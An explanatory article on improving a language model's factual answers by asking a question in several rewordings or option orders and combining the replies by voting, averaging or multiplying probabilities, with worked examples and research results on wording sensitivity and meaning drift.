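# Combining a language model's answers to several rewordings of a factual question

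## What is combining answers across rewordings, and what problem does it address?

A large language model's answer to a factual question can depend on how the question is worded. Combining answers across rewordings addresses this problem without changing the model. Software asks the model the same question in several wordings and merges the replies into one answer.

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, describe a model that completes "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. Both sentences call for the same fact, so at least one completion is wrong. Redpath, a Scottish painter, died in Edinburgh. Someone who asks only once gets one of these answers, with no hint that a different phrasing would have produced the other.

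### From one question to one combined answer

The procedure starts from the original question. A person, a set of templates or a language model produces several versions of it. Some may be rewordings, which ask for the same information in other words. Others may be format variants, which change the layout or type of the question, for instance the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. The model answers each version separately, without seeing the others, and a rule then merges the replies into the combined answer. Here is how that might go for Redpath, with invented probabilities:

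| Version | Probability of "Edinburgh" | Probability of "London" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did Anne Redpath die? | 0.50 | 0.40 | Edinburgh |
| In which city did Anne Redpath's life end? | 0.42 | 0.47 | London |
| What was Anne Redpath's place of death? | 0.55 | 0.33 | Edinburgh |
| Anne Redpath passed away in which city? | 0.52 | 0.38 | Edinburgh |
| Which city was Anne Redpath in when she died? | 0.41 | 0.46 | London |

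A plurality vote returns the answer that the model gave most often. Edinburgh wins with three versions out of five, a vote share of 60%. Probability averaging takes the mean of each column and also selects Edinburgh, by 0.48 to 0.41. A user who typed the second version would get London from the model alone and Edinburgh from the combination. With slightly different numbers, the combination could instead have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Test-time augmentation, a related method in computer vision, pools a classifier's outputs for several cropped or flipped copies of one image.

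### Why the wording matters at all

It may seem odd that a machine which "knows" where Redpath died should lose the fact when the verb changes. But a language model does not first turn the question into some wording-free query and then look up the answer. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the exact tokens that came before. For a question q and an answer a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is

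p(a | q) = p(a₁ | q) × p(a₂ | q, a₁) × p(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

Here q is a particular string of tokens. If q′ is another string with the same meaning, the formula doesn't require p(a | q) to equal p(a | q′). Training tends to bring the two probabilities close together, but when two candidate answers are almost equally probable, as in the second row of the table, a small shift is enough to change which one is more probable. This happens even under deterministic decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token.

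Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, traced such a shift inside Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. At each of the layers that process the model's input in sequence, they compared the probability of the first token of the right answer with that of a wrong one. With the original question, the right answer became increasingly probable relative to the wrong one in the later layers, but with a rewording of the same question, the wrong answer became the more probable of the two. This is a single illustrative case. They also checked across many questions whether the rewordings that caused errors were simply longer or grammatically more complex. They were not, since harmful and harmless rewordings overlapped heavily in both length and complexity.

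Fluency seems to have some effect. Hagström and colleagues found that awkward phrasing, such as "died at Edinburgh", affected how often their models gave matching answers, although a human reader easily understands it.

### How it differs from self-consistency

A common method called self-consistency asks a model the same question several times, with the wording fixed, and takes a vote on the answers. The answers can differ between runs because the software samples each token at random, in proportion to its probability.

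The second row of the table shows the difference most clearly. Of a thousand sampled answers to that one wording, about 470 will be London and 420 Edinburgh. London wins the vote, and taking more samples only makes that result more certain. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, explains this in statistical terms. An output's error consists of a bias, which depends on the wording, and a random part. Averaging K samples of one wording divides the variance of the random part by K but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging over K different wordings also averages their biases, so the result may be closer to the truth than the original wording's, or further from it. The same arithmetic applies outside robotics, though it describes averaging more exactly than voting.

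In one experiment, reported in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had models write out five lines of reasoning for each wording of a question, then put the resulting answers to a vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and agreement between rewordings of the same question fell by about 7%. Voting within each wording did not make answers more consistent across wordings. It may not have caused the drop, though, since the models also had to reason step by step, which several of them did badly.

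### Accuracy, stability and calibration

People who call a model "reliable" may mean any of three properties, and a method can improve one while leaving the others alone.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Stability, which many papers call consistency, is how often the model's answer stays the same when only the wording or format changes, whether or not the answer is correct. A model that says London to all five versions of the Redpath question is perfectly stable but always wrong. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Lunardi and colleagues found that the more accurate ones tended to be less stable, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more stable, with a correlation of 0.79. Stability is therefore some evidence of quality in a strong model but very poor evidence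 in a weak one.

A model's accuracy can stay the same across rewordings even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in two wordings. It gets 45 right in both wordings, 15 right only in the first, 15 right only in the second, and 25 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 60% in each wording, but at least 30 of its 100 answers changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that, in four models that answer questions about pathology images, rewording had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed between 8 and 23% of the answers.

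A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are correct. When Scale Labs first published results on its leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, every model it measured scored below 10% and had a calibration error above 80%. The models expressed great confidence in answers that were nearly all wrong. Vote shares may not be well calibrated either. If they were, answers that 60% of the rewordings agree on would be right about 60% of the time, but counting votes does not guarantee this.

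### How large the problem is

Early open models were very sensitive to wording. The largest model Hagström and colleagues tested, Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, was 75% accurate when asked for simple facts about people, places and products in the standard wording. It answered every wording correctly for only 43% of those facts.

In the broadest measurement, Lunardi and colleagues took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five rewordings of each, and gave all six versions to 34 models with deterministic decoding. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six versions for 15 to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It usually gave two different answers, and gave exactly three for fewer than 5% of questions on any benchmark.

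This range is specific to six wordings, because the share of questions with conflicting answers rose with each wording added. The average also includes six very weak models that scored 24%, about what a model would get by always choosing the same option. A model that does this never changes its answer, so these six probably make the group look more consistent than its competent members were. However, several of the most accurate models were among the most consistent, and even those date from 2024.

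Yu and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5, with a program they trained to write rewordings that keep a question's meaning but make models fail. They began with questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. Across three sets of factual questions, a single rewording produced a wrong answer in 4.5 to 9.9% of cases, and at least one of five rewordings did so in 12 to 26%. These rates are closer to a worst case than to what ordinary users experience, because users don't choose their wording to cause errors. The test also left out questions that GPT-5 first got wrong but might have answered correctly if they were reworded. Smaller models did far worse. Qwen2.5-3B failed on at least one of five rewordings for more than 70% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

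The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested the reliability of 18 current models on 544 elementary questions. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in four tries each, or 16 times out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and solved every family at least once, but they got credit for an average of 86% of families, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4%.

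Part of that drop is expected when a model must give 16 right answers in a row. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would clear only about 61% of the families. The leading models did much better than that, so they must fail repeatedly on a few families and hardly ever on the rest.

The exam is also an imperfect guide to factual questions. The variants may change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, so some of them have different answers. More than half of the questions (316 of 544) come with an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), and 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam favors questions that models were already known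 to get wrong. The exam does show that even the strongest models of late 2026 can score nearly perfectly on one try and still make mistakes on repeats and close variants.

### Does rigid scoring create the instability?

Some researchers think that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the way evaluators mark answers. If the answer key has "Edinburgh" and the model replies "the Scottish capital", a program that compares strings marks the reply wrong. If one version of the prompt tends to produce the first answer and another the second, the model will appear to get the fact wrong on the second version, even though only the phrasing of its answer has changed. A similar problem can arise in multiple-choice tests, where the software often uses the probability of each option instead of the answer the model would write.

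Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this idea on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers first by the usual rigid rules, where these existed, and then with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker that recognises equivalent expressions was about as steady as the judge, so the problem is crude rules, not rule-based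 scoring in general.

This is strong evidence against the large swings in benchmark scores that earlier work had reported, but much weaker evidence about individual questions, because losses and gains can cancel in an average, as in the 100-question example above. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model for each benchmark. The grade was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond, which has very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as a sign of robustness, but it also means that for more than a quarter of the questions, whether the model was right depended on the template. String matching can't explain this variation, because people did the grading. An unchanged grade can also hide a changed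 answer, since two different wrong answers both count as wrong.

Those templates changed the instructions around the question but not the question's wording. Lunardi and colleagues did reword the question, but they required a single-digit reply and scored the most probable token, which is close to the practice that Hua and colleagues criticise. Lunardi and colleagues kept the same template throughout, so a scoring fault could explain their result only if it affected some wordings of the question more than others. That is possible, but such a fault seems unlikely to account for most of the result.

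Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, avoid both weaknesses. Their models answered freely, with deterministic decoding, and a grader marked each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. They also filtered out rewordings that changed the meaning, and in a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed 92 to 98% of the time that the two questions asked the same thing. On SimpleQA, 29.7% of the questions drew more than one grade from GPT-4.1, even though it scored almost the same with the original wording (38.3%) as by plurality vote over all the wordings (38.4%). Some of those questions drew only wrong answers and refusals to guess, so the share that moved between right and not right is smaller. But these cases still show that rewording alone can turn an attempted answer into a refusal or the reverse, a difference that more lenient matching of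 answers would not remove.

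## How are the rewordings and format variants made, and do they still ask the same thing?

A vote over five versions of a question makes sense only if all five ask for the same fact. The versions are easy to produce, but keeping their meaning the same is harder than it looks. Users usually don't see the versions, so they can't catch changes in meaning.

### Four ways to reword a question

The answer to the question "In which town did Anne Redpath grow up?" is Hawick, a mill town in the Scottish Borders. The table gives an invented rewording of this question for each of four common methods, and each rewording has a flaw.

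| Method | Rewording | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | In which town did Anne Redpath mature? | "Mature" could refer to her painting |
| Translation into German and back | In which city did Anne Redpath grow up? | "Town" has become "city" |
| Hand-written template | Where did Anne Redpath grow up? | "Scotland" is now a right answer too |
| Language model | Which Borders mill town was the painter Anne Redpath's childhood home? | The rewording contains facts that the user did not supply |

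In synonym replacement, a program swaps words for synonyms from a thesaurus without changing the rest of the sentence. A thesaurus may list "mature" under "grow up" because their meanings overlap in some contexts, but a simple program can't check whether the sentence provides such a context. The risk of changing the question's meaning is greatest with technical terms. Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, analysed 132,000 prompt variants and attributed stable performance partly to specialist terms, which specify what a prompt is about. Replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart trouble" loses that precision.

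Translating a question into another language and back can change the sentence structure as well as the words. It also loses distinctions that the other language doesn't make. German uses "Stadt" for both towns and cities, so "town" may come back as "city", and a model that is unsure about Redpath's childhood may then be more likely to answer Edinburgh. Short questions often come back unchanged, so the two translations produce no new version.

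With templates, a person writes patterns such as "Where did [person] grow up?" and software fills in the name. The writer can check a pattern once and use it for thousands of questions. But each kind of fact needs its own patterns, which is impractical for a chatbot that takes questions about anything. Any mistake in a pattern also appears in every question made from it.

A language model can reword any question without advance preparation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, used a one-line instruction to get a single paraphrase. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, used one prompt to get several different paraphrases, with the suggestion to change synonyms or sentence structure. One call for k rewordings is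 usually cheaper than k calls. The model also generates each rewording with the earlier ones in its context, which makes repetition less likely. Under deterministic decoding, k identical calls would return the same rewording k times.

Models differ in how well they keep a question's meaning and how much they vary its wording. Yu and colleagues gave several models the same instruction to reword questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and had DeepSeek-V3 judge whether each rewording kept the meaning. Qwen2.5-3B kept it only 65% of the time. Qwen3-8B kept it 99% of the time, but mostly by changing very little. About 5% of its rewordings counted as highly varied, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V3. Near-copies keep the meaning but are not very useful, because the model being questioned will probably answer them as it answered the original.

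DeepSeek-V3's rewordings kept the meaning 96% of the time, but the model judged this itself, so the figure calls for some caution. Qwen2.5-32B also reached 96%, with even more varied rewordings. The instruction in this experiment asked for phrasing that would confuse a model, so an ordinary request might well change the meaning less.

### Changing the order of the options

Format variants leave the wording of the question alone, which removes many of these risks. The best understood variant applies to multiple-choice questions. Models often favor an option because it comes first (position bias) or because it carries a particular letter (label bias), as *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) explains. Software can counter both by asking the question with the options in several orders and averaging the probability of each option's content, wherever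 it appears. For m orders, the averaged probability of option o is

P̄(o) = (1/m) × [P₁(o) + P₂(o) + … + Pₘ(o)]

where Pⱼ(o) is the probability of whichever letter stands beside o in order j.

Four options have 24 possible orders, and n options have n!, so testing every order soon takes too much compute. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes a scheme that uses only the n cyclic orders. For four options these are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each option appears in each position exactly once.

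Averaging over the four cyclic orders can cancel the effect of position. Suppose the model's score for an option (the logarithm of its probability) is c + b, where c depends on the option's content and b on its position. Each option appears once in each position, so its average score is c + (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄)/4. The second term is the same for every option, so the average scores differ only because of content. The cancellation is approximate if we average probabilities instead of their logarithms. It also fails to the extent that the model reacts to something other than position, such as which option comes just before another.

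Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that they had compressed further by storing its weights at lower precision. The question was "Which items would be most useful at home during a power failure?", and the correct option was flashlights and extra batteries. The compressed model chose the letter A in all four cyclic orders of the options, so it was right only once. When its probabilities for each option were averaged over the four orders, however, the flashlights came first with 0.38, against 0.24 for the next option. Each option had benefited once from being in first position, so the model's weak preference for the correct content decided the result.

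Khan and colleagues chose that example using a rule that selects successful rescues. Across 1,200 questions from four benchmarks, averaging over the four cyclic orders raised accuracy from 49.4 to 54.8% for the uncompressed model and from 67.4 to 71.2% for the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging reduced the sensitivity to order but didn't remove it. The average over the four cyclic orders and the average over the same orders reversed selected different options for 19% of questions with the smaller model and 15% with the larger, compared with 42% and 28% for single orders. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how much a leading model would gain.

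*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity to option order from positional bias: a model with no overall positional bias may still change its answers when the options move, although a model that ignores order can't have a positional bias. Checking that a model chooses each letter about equally often therefore doesn't show that it ignores order.

Reordering the answer options usually preserves the question's meaning, but "all of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, and "both A and B" changes meaning when other options move into positions A and B. Chatbot users normally don't supply options, so this method applies mostly to tests and to systems with a fixed menu of answers.

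### Templates and punctuation

A template sets the capital letters, colons, line breaks and labels around the question. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) built templates from six components. One template might have "Question:" followed by options marked A) and B), and another might have "QUESTION-" followed by options marked 1. and 2. They measured the spread, the gap between a model's accuracy with its best template and with its worst.

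One remedy Seleznyov and colleagues tested was a template ensemble, which asks the same question in several templates and averages the probabilities. Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) had proposed it in *Mind Your Format* and found that sets of five templates raised accuracy for every model they evaluated. Seleznyov and colleagues had less success with eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The ensembles significantly reduced the spread for four of the eight models, but accuracy fell below that of an ordinary prompt. A single template sometimes did badly enough to pull down the average. Voronov and colleagues had warned that this could happen in small ensembles.

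For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues replaced averaging with a plurality vote, because commercial models don't always reveal their probabilities. The results on ten tasks were:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, vote | Spread, ordinary prompt | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

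The spread shrank in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, while accuracy hardly changed. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute this to voting, since a single bad template can't easily change the outcome. That is plausible, but they also changed the models and used fewer tasks when they switched to voting, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Stronger models may have had fewer bad templates to begin with.

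A rival method, batch calibration, did better on the open models. It estimates how much a model favors each answer across a batch of questions and subtracts that preference, which takes almost no extra computation. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. But it assumes the answers are fairly evenly distributed, and it degraded more than any other method when Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct 90% of the time. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it is little use for open factual questions.

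### From statements to open questions

Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Ask Me Anything*, changed the type of question. Their models often failed when given a statement and asked to answer "True or False", so they had the model turn the statement into a question and then answer it. "John went to the park" could become "Did John go to the park?" or "Where did John go?". They used three to six chains of prompts for each task and combined the answers. For most tasks they combined them with weak supervision, which uses the pattern of agreement among the chains to estimate how accurate each one is and which ones tend to fail together, without needing the correct answers.

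Much of the benefit came from changing the question format, before any answers were combined. On three language-understanding tasks, asking open questions instead of requiring a fixed label raised the average accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 41.7% to 71.5%. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because open questions were about a thousand times as common as true-or-false instructions in a sample of the model's training text. Their best-known result, a gain of 10.2 percentage points averaged across models and separate chains, was also measured before combining.

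Their factual results show the same thing. When GPT-J answered questions from memory, the new prompts raised its accuracy from 13.7 to 19.7% on Natural Questions and from 29.1 to 44.2% on WebQuestions. A plurality vote over the chains scored 19.6 and 44.1%, so combining added nothing. The WebQuestions prompts also had the model write down relevant background before answering, so the gain did not come purely from format. Combining did help on some other tasks. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy from 61.7 to 75.1%.

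Turning a statement into a question doesn't strictly preserve what the prompt asks. The answer to "Where did John go?" is a place, which software must then convert back into true or false, and that conversion can fail.

### Order, phrasing and language compared

Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tested 12 open models and varied one of three things: the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the phrasing of the problem, or its language. For each kind of variation, they measured how often a model's solutions led to its most common answer. The models were least sensitive to the order of the examples, with every score above 0.9, and most sensitive to language.

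A plurality vote over answers from the original wording and four rewriting procedures beat the ordinary prompt for all 12 models, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. Part of the gain came from better prompting. One procedure, which had the model simplify the problem and solve it in the same reply, beat the ordinary prompt for most models even without a vote.

The vote over languages used 250 problems that people had translated from English into ten other languages. It helped most models. Aya-expanse-32B rose from 86.0% in English to 90.8% with the vote, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 80.8% to 78.8%. Models could also do very poorly in individual languages. Phi-3-7B scored 89.2% in English and 5.2% in Telugu. A deployed system would have to translate each question by machine, with the risks described above.

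All the problems were school mathematics, where different wordings can lead a model to reach the same number by different methods. Recalling where a painter grew up takes little or no reasoning, so these gains may not extend to factual questions.

### How often the meaning drifts

Lai and colleagues also had each model rewrite the English problems and then solve the rewritten versions without seeing the originals. Accuracy fell for every model, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. A larger size did not reliably prevent the drop, since Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 94.6% to 88.9%. When Lai and colleagues inspected the rewritten problems by hand, they found that some had lost details. When the models saw the original beside the rewritten version, accuracy was within 2 points of its starting level, above or below. Including the original is an easy safeguard for a deployed system, but if every version contains it,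 the answers will probably be more alike and voting will correct fewer errors.

The Capital One and Maryland paper provides the clearest measurement of meaning drift on factual questions. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, reworded questions from HotpotQA, a set that often requires connecting two facts. It did this once with the correct answer shown and once without it. A smaller model then answered the questions using retrieved Wikipedia passages.

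| Questions | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0% | 42.0% |
| Reworded with the answer shown | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| Reworded without the answer | 27.4% | 35.4% |

Exact match requires the reply to equal the reference answer, while relaxed match only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the reply. The researchers attribute the fall to drift. In their example, the rewriter, which was not shown the answer "American", turned a question about a person's nationality into one about the person's ethnic background. A correct answer to the new question would probably be marked wrong.

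Drift is probably the main cause of the 9.6-point fall in exact match, but other factors also affect that figure. Relaxed match fell by only 6.6 points, which suggests that some rewordings changed the form of the answer but not the fact. A rewriter that has seen the answer may also produce easier questions. The researchers saw no rewording that contained the answer, but a rewording can hint at the answer without stating it.

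A deployed system can't show the rewriter the correct answer, because it doesn't have one. It could show the model's own first answer instead, but a rewriter told to produce questions that "Edinburgh" answers will tend to produce questions that favor Edinburgh, whether or not Edinburgh is right. The model's answers to the rewordings would then agree more often without being more accurate. Rewordings written with the correct answer in view will also tend to favor that answer, so an experiment that uses them will tend to overstate how well the method works in practice.

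### Filters for bad rewordings

Counting shared words takes the least compute of any filter, but it is also the least reliable. If the original question is "Where did Anne Redpath die?", then "Where did Anne Redpath live?" shares four of its five words but has a different meaning, while "What was Anne Redpath's place of death?" shares only her name but has the same meaning. A filter that required high overlap would keep the first and discard the second. Word counts are still useful for removing near-copies.

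Similarity scores from a neural network handle synonyms better, but a rewording with a high score can still lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues had Mistral 7B reword its instructions for a grammar-judging task. The rewordings scored 89 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common measure of this kind, yet accuracy fell from 62% to 39%. On several other tasks, accuracy fell little or not at all at similar scores. The large drop may not have been due to a change in meaning, because the new instructions were also much less predictable text for the model.

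A second language model can judge whether a rewording still asks the same thing. Yu and colleagues instructed their judge to reject any rewording that added a condition or other information, or that changed a name, time, place, number or relationship. It passed 87% of the rewordings from their trained rewriter. Two other judge models passed 84% and 86%, and human annotators, who checked a sample covering 100 questions, passed 83%. The model judges seem to have been slightly more lenient than the people. Similar pass rates don't show that the judges rejected the same rewordings.

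If each of five rewordings has a 0.83 probability of keeping the question's meaning, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is 0.83⁵, or about 39%. Voting can still work if one or two change the meaning. In the human check, most of the five rewordings kept the meaning for 96% of the questions.

An entailment test is stricter, because it compares the original question and the rewording in both directions. Software turns each question into a statement with a blank, such as "Anne Redpath grew up in the town of X" for the original and "Anne Redpath grew up in X" for the rewording. A model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another then checks whether each statement implies the other. The original implies the rewording but not the reverse, because X could be Scotland in the rewording, so the test rejects it as too broad. If only the rewording implied the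 original, it would be too narrow. The test depends on the model's accuracy, and a model that knows a lot about the subject may treat an added fact as if the original had implied it.

### Hints and assumptions from the rewriter

Added facts are a particular problem when the rewriting model has learned about the topic, because it tends to insert related details. A model that associates Redpath with painting and the Borders is likely to write "the painter Anne Redpath" or "Borders mill town". Both are true, but the second nearly gives away the answer. If the model wrongly associated her childhood with Edinburgh, it might ask "In which part of Edinburgh did Anne Redpath grow up?", and most replies would then name a district of Edinburgh. When the same model writes and answers the rewordings, one error can enter several versions at once, and the resulting agreement looks like evidence that the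 answer is correct.

The simplest way for a system to look for this is to list the names, places, dates, numbers and descriptions in each rewording and reject any rewording that contains one the original lacks. After collecting the answers, the system can also search the rewordings for them. If "Hawick" appears in a rewording but not in the user's question, the rewriter added it.

Neither check catches a hint like "Borders mill town" if the list covers only names and numbers. A third check would remove the subject's name from the rewording and ask the model the resulting question, "Which Borders mill town was the childhood home of this painter?" If the model gives Hawick a much higher probability here than after the original question with the name also removed, the rewording is supplying part of the answer.

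It may be easier to prevent the rewriter from adding its own knowledge to the question. Software can replace "Anne Redpath" with "Person X" before rewriting and restore the name afterwards, which gives the rewriter much less to add. This works less well when the rest of the question identifies the person anyway, or when the rewriter needs the name to understand the question.

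## How are the answers combined into one?

Software usually combines the answers by taking a plurality vote, averaging the model's probabilities, or multiplying them. All three rules give the same result when one answer is the most probable for every wording. Otherwise, they can give three different answers.

### One set of replies, three results

Suppose the software asks a question in three wordings, and the model gives the possible answers A, B and C these probabilities:

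| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Wording 2 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Wording 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Let n be the number of wordings and pⱼ(a) the probability of answer a after wording j. A plurality vote uses only the most probable answer for each wording:

V(a) = (number of wordings for which a is the most probable answer) / n

B comes first for wordings 2 and 3, so it wins with a vote share of 2/3.

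Probability averaging, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, takes the mean over the wordings, just as it does over option orders.

A scores (0.90 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or 0.37. C scores 0.32 and B scores 0.31, so A wins.

The product rule, or logarithmic opinion pool, multiplies the probabilities:

G(a) = [p₁(a) × p₂(a) × … × pₙ(a)]^(1/n) / Z

Z makes the scores add up to 1 and doesn't affect their order. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, multiplying the probabilities ranks the answers in the same order as averaging their log probabilities. The products are 0.009 for A, 0.002 for B and 0.017 for C, so C is chosen, although the model would not have answered C to any of the three wordings.

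### What each rule rewards

The vote counts only which answer comes first in each wording, regardless of the margin. B led C by only 0.02 in wordings 2 and 3, and its probability of 0.01 in wording 1 did not count against it. This limits the effect of one misleading wording, which gets only one vote. The vote fails when several wordings share a small bias. If wordings 2 and 3 are near-copies, for instance, the vote counts one slight preference for B twice.

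With averaging, strong support from any one wording can lift an answer to first place, and A wins only because of wording 1. This helps if wording 1 resembles the text from which the model learned the fact, but hurts if it contains a misleading hint. With n wordings, each can add at most 1/n to an answer's average, or 0.20 when there are five.

The product favors an answer that no wording makes very improbable. It fails when one faulty wording almost rules out the right answer. If wording 1 had given C a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.09, C would have fallen from first place to last. A probability of zero eliminates an answer whatever the other wordings give it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and notes that averaging has no such effect. Meaning drift could easily cause such a veto. For example, a rewording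 that asks which part of Edinburgh Anne Redpath grew up in makes "Hawick" very improbable.

A garbled wording is less dangerous if the model responds by giving every answer the same probability. The ranking of the answers then stays the same whether their probabilities are averaged or multiplied, though in a vote the garbled wording adds a random ballot. It also lowers the final confidence, and does so more under averaging than under multiplication. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers five forecasts of about 95%, one of which fails and becomes 50%. The plain average drops by about 9 points, but an average of log-odds, which is the product rule for a yes-or-no question, drops by only about 4. Even so, averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the plain average in that paper's tests.

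Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat averaging and multiplying as members of one family:

M(a) = [(p₁(a)^r + … + pₙ(a)^r) / n]^(1/r), rescaled to add up to 1

Setting r to 1 gives the average, and letting r approach 0 gives the product. Very large negative values give the minimum of the probabilities, and very large positive values give the maximum. For any r from 0 to 1, they proved that the combined probability of every answer is at least the geometric mean of its probabilities across the separate members, here the wordings. Outside that range, this is not guaranteed, as the example shows. The minimum rule gives B a probability of 0.05, below the geometric mean of its three probabilities, 0.13. The maximum rule gives C 0.24, below its geometric mean of 0.26.

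This is a good reason to prefer averages and products to more extreme rules. It doesn't show which of the two to use, because both can meet the guarantee and still rank different answers first. The guarantee also compares the combination with a typical wording, not the best one.

### Weights, and access to the model

Each rule has a weighted version for when some wordings deserve more trust than others. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and setting them all to 1/n gives the unweighted rules.

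| Rule | Weighted score of answer a | What the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Sum of wⱼ over the wordings whose top answer is a | Text only |
| Average | w₁ × p₁(a) + … + wₙ × pₙ(a) | Probabilities |
| Product | p₁(a)^w₁ × … × pₙ(a)^wₙ / Z | Probabilities |

The choice of weights can easily change the result. In the three-wording example, suppose wording 1 is given a weight and the other two wordings split the rest equally. Averaging then returns A if wording 1 has a weight of 1/3, C if it has 1/4, and B if it has 1/10. The weights therefore need some justification, such as each wording's accuracy on questions with known answers.

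*Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) scores each answer by its share of the votes and by how similar the model's internal activations were across the replies that gave it. The activations were recorded just before the model stated its choice. The score is λ times this similarity plus (1 − λ) times the vote share. On questions where the replies conflicted, plain voting was right 45 to 53% of the time, depending on the model, and the new score added 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Using a separate model to measure similarity from the text of the replies instead added 0.6 to 1.1 points, so much of the gain may not need access to the activations. Both versions required labelled questions to set λ. The prompts differed only in how they asked the model to reason.

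For multiple-choice questions, software can read the probability of each option's letter. For free-form answers, it must collect candidate answers and then have the model score each one under every wording.

When a commercial model doesn't reveal its probabilities, repeated sampling is a partial substitute. Drawing 100 replies to each wording in the example would give, on average, about 110 As, 93 Bs and 97 Cs in total. A wins, as it does with probability averaging, because the pooled counts estimate the average probabilities. Papers often call this majority voting too, although a vote with one deterministic reply per wording returns B. Sampling works badly for the product, because B would fail to appear in 100 replies to wording 1 about 37% of the time, and its estimated product would then be zero.

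### Deciding which answers are the same

Before counting free-text answers, software has to decide which ones match. Suppose five wordings of "Where was the mathematician Emmy Noether born?" produce the answers "Erlangen", "Erlangen, Germany", "erlangen.", "Nuremberg" and "Nuremberg". If only identical strings match, Nuremberg wins with two votes. If the software ignores capital letters and punctuation, Erlangen and Nuremberg tie at two each. Erlangen, the right answer, wins only if "Erlangen, Germany" counts as the same place.

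The simplest approach is to normalise the strings before comparing them. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) removes capitalisation, punctuation and articles from short texts, and units and thousands separators from numbers. Such rules take little compute and are predictable, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) warns that they can match different answers and miss equivalent ones, such as "the FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

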